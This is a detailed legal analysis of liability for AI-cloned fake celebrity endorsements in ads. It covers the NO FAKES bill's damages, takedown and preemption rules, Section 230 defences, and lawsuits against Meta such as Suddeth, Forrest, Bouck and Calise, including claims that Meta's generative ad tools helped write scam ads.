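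A program that clones whatever voice the customer uploads would normally meet none of the three tests. A website that offered a ready-made "Mark Cuban voice" without Cuban's permission would be more likely to be liable. The bill refers to one or more "individuals", so a site could not escape liability just by offering thousands of voices. Tennessee's tool clause is less clear on this point because it refers to a single "particular, identifiable individual".

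Under the bill, the maker of a tool that meets none of the tests is not "directly or secondarily liable" for replicas that customers publish. The developer in the supplement case would keep this protection even if it ignored the actor's complaints and let the seller go on making videos. The same conduct could make it liable in Illinois. The protection applies only to claims under the bill, so it would not decide whether a developer can be liable for negligence under state law. IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) lists OpenAI among the bill's supporters, which is unsurprising because the bill protects general-purpose models so well.

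Critics still think the tool provision is too broad. The free-speech group FIRE warns in *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression* that "primarily designed" is vague enough to catch open-source developers whose models sometimes produce a face resembling a real person. That seems unlikely, since the tests concern people the tool specifically identifies. Inserra goes further and says it would become illegal to build a tool merely "capable of" making a replica, but the safe harbor for general tools contradicts this. A more realistic risk is that an app store would remove a lawful tool after a weak complaint because checking the complaint would cost more than the app was worth.

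### Damages

A successful claimant would receive the greater of a fixed sum or actual damages plus the defendant's profits. If the supplement seller had taken $800,000 from buyers, the actor would probably ask for profits. The fixed sums would matter more to a doctor whose endorsement has no market price. A company that faked the doctor's endorsement would owe at least $25,000 per work, compared with $750 under California law. Courts could add punitive damages for wilful violations and would have to award legal fees to a successful claimant.

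A platform that made a good-faith effort to follow the notice rules but still failed to qualify for the safe harbor would owe $25,000 per work. Without that effort, it would owe $5,000 for each unauthorised display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work, a cap it would reach after 150 of them. One of the Musk ads was shown at least 5,000 times, so a similar ad would reach the cap within the first 3 percent of its showings.

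Suppose the platform received valid notices about all ten supplement ads and left them up. If each ad counted as a separate work, the platform would owe $250,000 with a good-faith effort and as much as $7.5 million without one. But the bill does not define "work", so the platform could argue that ten ads using the same clip under different headlines count as only one, which would lower the maximum to $750,000.

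The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, has warned that about 1,300 uploads could expose a platform to more than $1 billion in damages, according to Inserra. The arithmetic is roughly right, since 1,334 works at $750,000 each come to just over $1 billion. But the platform would owe that much only if it left up every work after valid notices and made no good-faith effort to comply. With such an effort, it would owe about $33 million. If it removed all the works promptly and met the other conditions, it would owe nothing.

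NetChoice, another technology trade group, argues that the gap between $25,000 and $750,000 would push platforms to remove lawful content, but the gap mainly gives them a reason to set up a proper complaints system. The pressure to remove content arises because a platform pays nothing for deleting a lawful video but at least $25,000 for wrongly leaving up an unlawful one. The bill reduces this pressure only slightly. A registered platform that reasonably believed a video was not a digital replica would owe only actual damages, but one that reasonably believed the video was satire would get no similar protection.

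### Section 230 and state law

Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". The bill declares that the law creating the new right falls in this category, so a platform sued under that law would have to rely on the bill's own safe harbor instead of Section 230. Courts disagree about whether state publicity claims also count as intellectual property, and the bill would not settle that question because its declaration covers only the federal right.

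The bill would displace some state claims over digital replicas, but probably few that involve fake endorsements. Its preemption clause applies to replicas "in an expressive work", a term the bill does not define. Courts often distinguish expressive works from advertising, so a fake endorsement in an ad may fall outside the clause.

Even for expressive works, the bill preserves state claims that existed on January 2, 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would survive, as would the Illinois amendments, which took effect one day before the cutoff. Washington's 2026 provisions on forged likenesses and California's SB 1111 came later, so they would be more exposed to preemption if a court treated a video ad as an expressive work. Celebrities in states with weak publicity laws would gain the most from the bill. Those in states with older protections could bring state and federal claims together, which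 supports NetChoice's complaint that the bill does not create a uniform national standard.

### The free-speech dispute

The sponsors present the bill partly as a response to fraud. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office says in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026) that AI should not give scammers "a free pass" to exploit people's voices and likenesses. Most opponents accept that the law can punish fake endorsements. FIRE points out that state publicity laws already cover advertising and that the First Amendment does not protect fraud. It objects that the new right would reach far beyond ads, into history, art and politics.

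The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire, parody and fleeting uses, along with ads for such works if the replica is relevant to them. Inserra objects that this is a closed list, and that some exceptions apply only to "bona fide" uses or uses "consistent with the public interest", conditions the First Amendment does not contain. Inserra's best example is from the committee's meeting, where Senator Peter Welch argued that the bill was needed to stop an AI-generated political ad attacking Representative Becca Balint, one of its House sponsors, because the ad "was not satire". The Constitution strongly protects political attacks whether or not they are satirical, so a court might well reject Welch's reading, but a platform that received a complaint might remove the ad before a court ruled.

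A weaker example comes from FIRE, which imagines a teacher facing thousands of dollars in damages for showing pupils a realistic AI video of Ronald Reagan. The 2026 bill exempts accredited nonprofit schools and their employees when they have no commercial purpose. Reagan died in 2004, so his heirs would also have to register the right and show recent authorised public use of his voice or likeness before they could sue. Documentary makers have more reason to worry, because their exception does not apply if a replica gives the false impression that the footage is authentic.

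The takedown system worries civil-liberties groups most. The digital-rights group EFF and other organisations warned the committee about a "heckler's veto", in which one person's complaint is enough to silence lawful speech. Inserra cites studies of copyright takedowns in which the share of false or improper notices ranged from 5 to 70 percent. Inserra also objects that a clerk could order a platform to identify an anonymous critic without a judge considering whether the complaint had merit. The bill penalises false notices to discourage abuse, but the critic would have to pay to sue.

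Both supporters and opponents of the bill can cite Supreme Court precedent. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), a television station had broadcast a performer's entire human-cannonball act on the news, and the Court held that the First Amendment did not bar his publicity claim. Supporters can cite the case to show that free speech does not always defeat a person's control over their own performance. Opponents can cite *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The main opinion held that speech does not lose protection simply because it is false, but it distinguished lies told to obtain money. A court that followed this reasoning could leave the NO FAKES right intact for pill ads while narrowing it for political videos.

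The objections are much weaker for fake endorsements. A platform rarely has to decide whether an ad for joint pills is satire. If it receives a complaint, it still has to decide whether the celebrity consented, which can be difficult now that some celebrities license AI versions of themselves. A rival could send a false notice to interrupt a genuine campaign, but the brand could answer with a signed licence.

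A bill limited to advertising would avoid most of this dispute and could still keep the takedown duty and the exception to Section 230. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) and other groups thought an earlier version of NO FAKES would struggle to survive constitutional review, and they urged the committee to pursue "narrowly tailored solutions." A narrower bill would not satisfy musicians and actors worried about fake songs and performances. FIRE's alternative is to rely on existing law, but a publicity claim against the advertiser is of little use when nobody can find the advertiser.

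### Progress in the Senate

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026, according to Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. Although the vote was unanimous, Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised concerns about free speech, and Democrat Alex Padilla raised concerns about the duties on platforms.

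The bill also became part of a negotiation over state AI laws. Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the Trump administration was offering to support NO FAKES and children's online-safety legislation if Congress blocked states from regulating AI. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Trump over the summer that the combined package could not pass the Senate.

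On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass NO FAKES by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee. He asked whether it might cover satire from *The Onion* or the AI-generated images that Trump shares online, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The satire exception should protect *The Onion*, but Trump's images are harder to classify because some may be neither parody nor obvious commentary. Senator Chris Coons, the bill's other lead sponsor, replied that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

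Another request to pass the bill failed on November 17, and no Senate vote had followed by early December. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. If enacted, it will take effect 180 days later and will not apply to ads that ran before enactment.

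## Platforms should not answer for advertisers' content: the case for Section 230

Congress has not passed the NO FAKES bill, so a platform facing a lawsuit over a fake endorsement can still try to rely on Section 230. Defenders of Section 230 include technology companies, free-speech groups and some law professors. They argue that whoever made the ad should answer for it, and that holding the platform liable would push it to remove lawful material too. Courts have mostly agreed with them about scam ads. In March 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by two financial advisers whose identities scammers had used on Meta's platforms.

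### The three-part test

Section 230(c)(1) bars courts from treating an "interactive computer service", which includes websites and apps, as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen recounted the origins of Section 230 in the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Before 1996, an online service that removed some offensive posts could become liable for the ones it missed. In 1995, a New York court held the service Prodigy responsible for a user's accusations against a brokerage firm, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Such rulings gave services a reason not to moderate at all, and Congress wanted to remove that reason.

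A platform has a defence under section 230(c)(1) if three things are true:

- It provides or uses an interactive computer service.
- Someone else provided the information behind the claim.
- The claim would treat the platform as the publisher or speaker of that information.

Facebook is clearly an interactive computer service. To decide whether a claim treats Facebook as a publisher, judges look at what the company would have had to do to avoid liability. If it would have had to monitor or remove other people's material, Section 230 bars the claim, whether the claimant calls it defamation, negligence or false endorsement.

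Section 230 usually protects a platform even when it knows about the material. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unknown person posted fake ads for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call the home number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. He complained to AOL repeatedly, and at one point he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after his complaints, because liability based on notice would encourage services to delete whatever anyone complained about. Because this protection continues after notice, the takedown rules in the NO FAKES bill could not work without an exception to Section 230.

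### Material contribution and neutral tools

Lawsuits over ads often depend on who provided the information. Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing material, so a platform and an advertiser can both be providers of the same ad. But almost every website helps develop its users' posts in some sense, if only by formatting them. Courts therefore ask whether the platform materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

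The Ninth Circuit developed this test in cases about other kinds of websites. In *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), someone posted a fake dating profile of an actress, Christianne Carafano, using her photographs. She sued the dating site for misappropriating her identity, among other claims. The site had supplied a questionnaire with ready-made answers, but the court held that Section 230 protected the site because the user had chosen the answers.

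The court limited Section 230 protection in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site matched people looking for shared housing. It required them to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter listings. The court held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content by requiring it. However, Section 230 still protected the site for whatever users wrote in an open comments box.

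In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a mother sued the operator of Experience Project, a website of anonymous discussion groups, after her son died from drugs he had bought through it. The site had recommended groups to users and notified them of new posts. The Ninth Circuit called these features "tools meant to facilitate the communication and content of others" and held that they were not themselves content. A tool can therefore count as neutral even if it steers people towards something unlawful, as long as it treats lawful and unlawful material alike.

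### Why paid ads usually get the same protection

Section 230 covers "any information" from another provider, with no exception for information that someone paid to publish, and taking a fee doesn't make a platform the author of an ad.

In the leading case, *Goddard v. Google* (2009), a phone user sued Google over ads for mobile services that had led to unauthorised charges on her bill. She pointed out that Google's keyword tool suggested "free ringtone" to advertisers who typed "ringtone". The judge considered the tool neutral because advertisers decided whether to use the phrase and what to sell. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said in American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* that courts had since widely applied Section 230 to claims over fraudulent ads. He regards recent rulings against Meta as outliers. Bloomberg Government's *Meta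 Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* instead argues that decisions from the federal court in northern California are changing the pattern.

In June 2026, Meta's lawyers cited *Goddard* in asking a court in Washington, D.C. to dismiss the Consumer Federation of America's suit over scam ads. Meta's *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that tools for choosing an audience are as neutral as keyword suggestions, and that it was irrelevant whether Meta knew that particular ads were fraudulent. Ben Winters of the Federation accused Meta of "weaponizing" a law Congress designed to support open communication. No ruling on Meta's request had emerged by early December.

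### *Suddeth v. Meta*

John Suddeth and Sara Perkins are financial professionals in Florida, and Suddeth has worked in investment management for more than 35 years. In their *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), they alleged that scammers had impersonated them to promote shares in Pheton Holdings, a Chinese healthcare company.

Ads on Facebook and Instagram showed Suddeth's name, his headshot and quotations he never gave. People who responded ended up in a WhatsApp group, where someone posing as Suddeth urged them to "savor every opportunity" to buy Pheton shares and predicted a price of $45 to $50. This was a pump-and-dump scheme, in which organisers talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares to the people they persuaded. On July 29, 2025, Pheton lost about 90 percent of its market value within minutes.

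The complaint described headshots, forged logos and edited video rather than AI clones, but the same Section 230 question would arise if a scammer cloned a voice without Meta's help.

Suddeth and Perkins sued for themselves and for other professionals whom scammers had impersonated. They brought false-endorsement, right-of-publicity, consumer-protection and contract claims. They said Meta had reviewed the ads, then used machine learning to show them to the people most likely to respond. They argued that Meta had helped develop the false message by amplifying it. They also alleged that a coalition of state attorneys general had warned Meta about ads like these in June 2025, the month before the Pheton collapse.

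Richard Seeborg, chief judge of the federal trial court for northern California, dismissed the complaint on March 24, 2026, in his *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend*. He called the amplification theory "nothing more than an averment of facilitation", meaning that the advisers had accused Meta only of making the fraud easier. The scammers alone had chosen to use the advisers' likenesses and invent the endorsements. Meta's delivery tools might well have helped the scheme succeed, but they were as neutral as the recommendations in *Dyroff*.

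Seeborg distinguished *Forrest v. Meta* and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), in which the claimants alleged that Meta's tools had helped make the ads.

Seeborg also rejected the advisers' attempts to get around Section 230. He held that, under Ninth Circuit precedent, their identity claims did not qualify for the intellectual-property exception. The advisers had presented their consumer-protection claims as complaints about Meta's own statements and its failure to combat known scams. Seeborg compared these with the failure-to-warn claim in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a case against a dating app where a boy had met men who assaulted him. The Ninth Circuit had held that a service does not have to warn users merely because others use it to commit crimes.

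Section 230 did not bar two of the claims, but they failed for other reasons. The advisers said that Meta had broken its contract with them, but its terms prohibited advertisers from running scams and did not promise that Meta would take any specific action against scams. The advisers also argued that Meta was unjustly keeping its revenue from the ads, but that claim depended on some other violation of the law, which they had not adequately alleged. Seeborg gave them 21 days to file a new version of their complaint.

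In their amended complaint, the advisers added a negligence claim but dropped their claims about the ads, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026). They conceded that the impersonation had happened only in WhatsApp group chats. On May 21, Meta called that concession "fatal" and asked Seeborg to dismiss the case without another chance to amend.

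The change makes *Suddeth* a poorer test of liability for advertising. WhatsApp encrypts its chats so that only the participants can read them, and Meta does not review those messages or sell them as ads. The advisers therefore gave up the facts that most clearly distinguish a paid ad from an ordinary post.

At a hearing on August 6, Seeborg called Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. No ruling had emerged by early December 2026.

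### Imperfect screening and the removal of lawful speech

Defenders of Section 230 say that no company can screen material on this scale without mistakes. Meta says that "our enforcement isn't perfect" and that both machines and people make errors. It removed 159 million scam ads in a year. If it had missed one for every hundred it removed, about 1.6 million would still have run, and each could have led to a lawsuit.

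Automated screening also makes it hard to decide what a company knows. Seeborg thought even a cursory look at the ads in *Bouck* should have aroused suspicion, and he was unimpressed by Meta's reply that software had reviewed them. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, calls the judge's treatment of this issue superficial. He argues that a court should think carefully about when a machine "knows" something before it treats a program's approval as a company's knowledge.

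EFF acknowledges that Meta can afford to defend itself, but it worries more about the people who use these services. A platform that expects years in court may delete posts after baseless legal threats, filter material in advance or stop hosting other people's speech. Section 230 also protects local internet providers, community message boards and bloggers who host comments, and they could run out of money before winning in court. The Ninth Circuit similarly described the law in *Roommates.com* as protection against "costly and protracted legal battles" as well as liability.

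### The 2026 ruling on early appeals

The cost of defending a case became more pressing on August 10, 2026, when the Ninth Circuit decided *California v. Meta*. The litigation involved claims that Facebook and Instagram are addictive and was not about ads. A trial judge had held that Section 230 barred some claims but let others continue, and Meta appealed immediately.

A defendant normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. A narrow exception covers orders that, among other conditions, an appeals court could not effectively review later. Meta argued that its case qualified because Section 230 gave it a right to avoid the lawsuit, which it would lose by going to trial. The court disagreed, holding that Section 230 provides a defence to liability rather than immunity from suit, so an appeal after final judgment is sufficient.

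Meta relied on Section 230's provision on state law, under which "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under a state law that conflicts with the section. Meta argued that the second phrase would be redundant if the first protected only from liability. Nguyen answered that Congress might have included both phrases to cover court injunctions as well as orders by state agencies. The only other federal appeals court to decide the question directly had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

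Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the right to an early appeal is what made the law effective. EFF objects that the judges ignored what *Roommates.com* had established about legal battles. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, explains that early appeals are generally not allowed because a company that could appeal each decision separately could prolong a case indefinitely and make it more expensive.

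The ruling matters for fake endorsements because Meta's terms require its users' disputes to be heard in California, where federal courts must follow the Ninth Circuit. Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start, as Seeborg did less than six months after the advisers sued. Platforms bear the extra cost when a trial judge refuses to dismiss, though they can ask that judge for permission to appeal early. Meta asked in the addiction litigation, and the judge refused.

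### How well these reasons fit advertising

The argument about imperfect screening is weaker for ads than for ordinary posts. An advertiser has to open an account, pay and pass a review, which gives the platform a chance to check who is buying. Suddeth and Perkins, citing reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, alleged that Meta allowed accounts between eight and 32 automated "strikes" for financial fraud before banning them. They also alleged that Meta dropped a plan to verify advertisers because it feared losing revenue. If the allegations are true, Meta missed some scam ads because of business decisions rather than the limits of its technology. But verification would not catch everything, because a scammer can rent someone else's trusted account, and proof of a buyer's identity doesn't show that a celebrity agreed to appear.

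The danger to lawful speech is also smaller with ads, because a platform loses a fee when it rejects one but loses very little when it deletes a free post. A large enough penalty would still outweigh the fee. Suppose a platform earned $400 from each ad and owed $25,000 for each fake one. It would lose money on average if more than 1.6 percent of the ads were fake, even before paying for reviews. It might respond by refusing every health ad that features a doctor, including the genuine ones. A delay of a few days while the platform checked a licence would be easier to justify, since most product ads can wait, though political ads just before an election cannot.

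Legal costs are unlikely to ruin Meta, which had about $201 billion in revenue in 2025, roughly 98 percent of it from advertising, according to American Banker. They are a greater threat to a blogger whose site displays ads from an outside network. Congress could protect such bloggers by limiting any new liability to companies that review and sell the ads themselves.

The law for older media suggests what might happen if Section 230 did not cover ads. In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a magazine whose "gun for hire" ad led to a murder. But the magazine was liable only because the ad itself made the danger obvious, and the court did not expect publishers to investigate every ad. The Lanham Act limits claims against innocent publishers of paid ads, including electronic ones, to an injunction against running the ad again. California's exemption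 for unknowing advertising media would also still apply.

Without Section 230, a platform would therefore not automatically owe damages for every fake it missed. The main change would be that complaints would affect its liability. If the actor in the supplement ad told the platform that the endorsement was fake and the platform kept running the ad, it could no longer claim to be innocent. The platform would also have a reason to act on false complaints, as the court in *Zeran* feared, though a genuine advertiser could respond by showing its licence.

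These are mostly arguments for amending Section 230, because a court cannot easily add an exception for paid material when Congress did not include one. The SAFE TECH Act, a Senate bill first introduced in 2021, would have removed the protection for paid content, but it never passed. Under current law, the platform that ran the supplement ad has a strong defence for approving the seller's clip and choosing its audience, unless the actor's claim falls within the intellectual-property exception. The defence is weaker for the ten variants, because the platform's own tool wrote the headlines that used the actor's name.

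## Platforms should answer for ads they help make or promise to police

Section 230 protects a platform only from liability for information that someone else provided, so people suing Meta over fake endorsements base their claims on what the company itself did. Some say its software wrote part of the ad. Others accuse it of breaking a promise to its users, knowingly helping a fraud, or misleading the public about how safe its platforms are. Judges have let several of these claims go ahead, but none had gone to trial by early December 2026.

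### Andrew Forrest's lawsuit

Scammers used the likeness of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, in Facebook ads for fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes. He sued Meta in California, alleging that it had known about such ads since 2019 and failed to stop them. He also alleged that its advertising tools, some of which use AI, had helped create the ads as well as deliver them.

On June 17, 2024, Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the two sides disagreed about whether Meta had materially contributed to the ads, a factual dispute he could not settle from the complaint alone. According to Midpage's case summary, *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), Forrest can pursue claims for misappropriation of his name and likeness and for negligence. Pitts dismissed the claims for failure to warn and unjust enrichment but allowed Forrest to rewrite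 them.

The misappropriation claim could matter a great deal to celebrities because, if a jury accepted it, the platform would be liable for using the celebrity's identity, just as the seller would be. Meta argued that other people had made the ads and that advertisers were not paying it for their content. Pitts thought it enough, at this stage, that Forrest accused Meta of using his likeness for its own commercial gain. California's common-law version of the claim does not require knowledge, so a celebrity relying on it would not have to show that anyone at Meta knew the ad was fake.

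In June 2026, American Banker reported that the case was in discovery, the stage at which each side hands over evidence. No later ruling had emerged by early December. Discovery matters here because only Meta's records can show which tools the scammers used and what those tools added.

### The tools in *Bouck v. Meta*

The investors in *Bouck* say they lost more than $300 million on shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock. Ads on Facebook and Instagram seemed to show Kevin O'Leary, another *Shark Tank* investor, and Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, promoting trading groups. People who responded ended up in WhatsApp chats, where fake advisers recommended the shares and offered to reimburse investors for losses of up to 80 percent. The price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days in January 2025, then fell to 15 cents the next day.

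On March 24, 2026, the day he dismissed *Suddeth*, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg let the *Bouck* investors proceed. They had made an allegation missing from *Suddeth*, that Meta's software had generated some of the text and images in the ads. The fullest account of the ruling comes from the Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet, in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*. It describes three tools:

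- Flexible Format chooses which of the advertiser's images to show, how to lay them out and where the ad appears.
- Dynamic Creative combines the images, text and audio that the advertiser supplied into new versions for different viewers.
- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to alter images, write new text and add buttons, such as a link to a WhatsApp group.

Meta called its tools neutral. Seeborg answered that Section 230 lets a service structure the information its users provide, but not create the information itself. He relied on a test by a Reuters journalist, who asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad aimed at people interested in making 10 percent a week. The tool repeated that offer and added new lines, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg wrote that scammers might have inspired such wording, "but that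 language is still the creation of Meta" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026).

That reasoning fits the statute well, because a platform can be a provider of an ad alongside the advertiser, even if the advertiser had the idea. It also fits *Carafano*, the fake dating profile case, because the user there chose among answers the site had written in advance, while a scammer who types one line into Advantage+ Creative gets back claims that nobody chose beforehand.

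Seeborg is less persuasive where he follows *Forrest* in suggesting that optimising an ad's appearance could be enough to make Meta a co-author. Flexible Format and Dynamic Creative only select and rearrange what the advertiser uploaded, much as the website in *Dyroff* selected which posts to recommend. If choosing a layout were enough, platforms would lose their protection for most online ads, because almost every platform adapts ads to the screen.

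The Reuters test shows that the tool could write fraudulent copy when a journalist asked for it, but not that it wrote the ads the investors saw. The complaint alleged that scammers had used Meta's tools to make variations of the Subramanian ads, and Seeborg had to accept that allegation as true at this stage. At trial, the investors would have needed the actual ads and a record of who or what wrote each line.

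A federal appeals court had already accepted a similar argument about human staff in *FTC v. LeadClick*, the case about the fake news sites selling weight-loss products. The court rejected a Section 230 defence partly because LeadClick's employees had told affiliates how to change their content. Those employees understood what they were reading, which is harder to say of a text generator.

### Knowledge when software reviews the ads

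Losing Section 230 protection did not make Meta liable. To win on aiding and abetting fraud under California law, the investors had to show that Meta knew about the fraud and gave it substantial assistance. Seeborg agreed with Meta that the company had to know about the particular fraud, not just that scammers used its platforms.

He thought Meta might have gained that knowledge through its review process. Approving an ad would not normally prove that a company knew it was fraudulent, but he considered these ads "facially ridiculous". One showed Subramanian offering free stock tips through an outfit called "AI Investment" instead of her employer, with daily returns three to four times what US shares earn on average in a year. He thought a jury could infer that Meta knew such an ad was a fraud if it passed review.

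Meta replied that software had reviewed the ads. Seeborg called this answer "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software and could not then claim not to know what it approved. He also suggested that Meta might have learned of the fraud earlier, when a scammer asked Meta's tool for an ad combining a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits.

Tushnet objects that Seeborg treats general knowledge of scams as knowledge of one scam, and that he penalises Meta for having automated review instead of none. The second objection recalls the Prodigy ruling, which made a service liable because it moderated some posts. The risk of discouraging review is smaller under *Bouck*, because the platform's knowledge matters only if it helped make the ad. Abolishing review also wouldn't protect a platform if a court accepted that the platform learned of the fraud when its tool wrote the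 text.

Tushnet also asks how investors could reasonably have relied on an ad so absurd that any reviewer should have rejected it. Since *Seeger v. Odell* (1941), California courts have judged reliance by the victim's own intelligence and information, and have refused recovery only when believing the lie was manifestly unreasonable. A retiree may know far less about typical scams than a company that removes millions of them. But an ad's absurdity, which helps prove Meta's knowledge, also makes the investor's reliance harder to prove.

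Lawyers also disagree about the reach of the March ruling. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think that if other courts follow Seeborg, Section 230 may no longer protect platforms from liability for what their own generative tools produce. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that he accepted the investors' allegations without testing them, and that his decision does not bind other courts. Goldman, the law professor who regards *Forrest* and *Bouck* as outliers, says the ruling could be read to cover anything new that a generative model writes, whether or not it appears in an ad.

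### The securities law that ended *Bouck*

The investors' success in March gave Meta a new way to defeat them. Its lawyers argued that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the investors were really suing over false statements that led them to buy shares. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, or SLUSA, bars most class actions of that kind under state law. Congress passed SLUSA because investors had begun using state law to avoid a 1995 law that made federal securities class actions harder to bring.

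SLUSA bars a claim when five conditions hold:

- The case is a covered class action, which generally means one that seeks damages for more than 50 people.
- The claim relies on state law.
- The plaintiffs accuse the defendant of a misrepresentation or other deception.
- The deception was "in connection with" the purchase or sale of a security.
- The security is a covered one, which generally means that it trades on a national exchange.

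Only the fourth condition was in dispute. The investors argued that the ads never mentioned China Liberal and only persuaded them to join chat groups. Seeborg rejected this argument in the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, June 11, 2026). The Supreme Court had held in *Chadbourne & Parke v. Troice* (2014) that the deception must make a significant difference to someone's decision to buy or sell. The investors themselves claimed they would not have joined the groups or bought the shares without the apparent endorsements. Seeborg thought they were trying "to have it both ways", because SLUSA applied if the endorsements mattered, and Meta had not caused the loss if they didn't.

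He dismissed the case without prejudice, which leaves the investors free to sue under federal securities law or in a form that SLUSA does not cover. Both options are difficult. The Supreme Court does not allow private plaintiffs to sue for merely aiding a securities fraud, and in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) it held that the "maker" of a false statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it. A scammer who approves and publishes the tool's wording probably has that authority. An investor could avoid SLUSA by suing alone under state law, but few could afford to.

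On July 17, another judge of the same court applied SLUSA to two related cases, *Daigneau v. Meta* and *Irving v. Meta*. The plaintiffs had bought shares in Ostin Technology and Jayud Global Logistics after seeing ads they said Meta's tools had helped develop. *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in August that investors in two related cases had appealed after losing in a single SLUSA order, which matches *Daigneau* and *Irving*. An appeal would let the Ninth Circuit decide whether Seeborg read SLUSA correctly, though the court might not address his views on AI tools.

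### Would the supplement ad escape?

The buyers of the fake joint pills would not face this obstacle. If all 2,000 of them brought a class action against the platform under state law, their case could satisfy the first three SLUSA conditions but not the last two, because pills are not securities. The buyers could then argue, as the *Bouck* investors did, that the platform's ad-generation tool generated part of the deception. Most cryptocurrency scams should also fall outside SLUSA, because coins do not normally trade on a national stock exchange.

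However, the buyers would have more trouble proving knowledge than the investors did. Actors do endorse joint supplements, and many lawful ads claim that pills helped a bad knee. Nobody had complained about this ad, and a jury could hardly infer that the platform knew about the fraud just because its software approved it. The Musk ads about a "fridge trick" said to reverse diabetes would make a stronger case, because both the claim and the endorser are implausible.

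The buyers would also have to connect the tool to the part of the ad that deceived them. The seller uploaded the cloned voice, and the tool wrote the ten variants. The tool adds to the false endorsement if it writes a headline saying that the actor swears by the pills, but not if it only writes "Order today." Since each buyer may have seen a different variant, the platform could argue that their claims are too varied for a class action.

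The actor has a better claim than the buyers because several headlines put the actor's name next to the product. The platform could reply under *Suddeth* that the seller alone chose whom to impersonate. That reply is weaker when the platform's tool repeated the name in sentences it wrote. The common-law misappropriation claim also does not depend on what the platform knew. An actor in California would still need to show that the platform used the name to its own advantage, as Forrest alleges.

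Even if courts fully accepted this theory, it would not cover many fake endorsements, because a seller can make the whole video without the platform's tool and then upload it. A platform could also program its tool to refuse to write about named people or to repeat only what the advertiser typed. That would remove one way of multiplying fakes, but the original clip would still run, and Section 230 would probably protect the platform that ran it.

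### Broken promises: *Calise v. Meta*

The breach-of-contract claim covers ads the platform did not help write. Christopher Calise paid about $49 for a car-engine assembly kit he had seen advertised on Facebook, and it never arrived. Anastasia Groschen bought a toy that looked nothing like the one advertised. In 2021 they sued Meta on behalf of users like them. Neither ad involved a celebrity, but Meta's promises would apply equally to a user who fell for a fake endorsement.

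The plaintiffs in *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* alleged that Meta sought out advertisers in China even though nearly 30 percent of those advertisers' ads broke its rules, and that it told staff to ignore violations. The trial judge dismissed all their claims under Section 230. Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion for the Ninth Circuit (2024) revived part of the case. For each claim, he asked where Meta's legal duty came from and what that duty would require Meta to do.

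A contractual duty comes from the defendant's own promise. Nelson relied on *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), in which a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her that included nude photographs. Yahoo promised to take them down but did not. The Ninth Circuit let her sue over the promise, even though keeping it would have meant removing someone else's content. If Meta had likewise bound itself to act against scam ads, Section 230 did not protect it from a claim that it failed to do so.

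The other claims were for negligence, unjust enrichment and violating California's unfair-competition law. Nelson held that they failed because, as the plaintiffs had framed them, they would all require Meta to vet other people's ads. He also held that seeking out and assisting advertisers did not make Meta a co-creator, because the plaintiffs had not alleged fraud in most of those ads. This part of *Calise* binds Seeborg and Pitts, who could let negligence claims proceed only because the plaintiffs before them said that Meta had helped make the ads.

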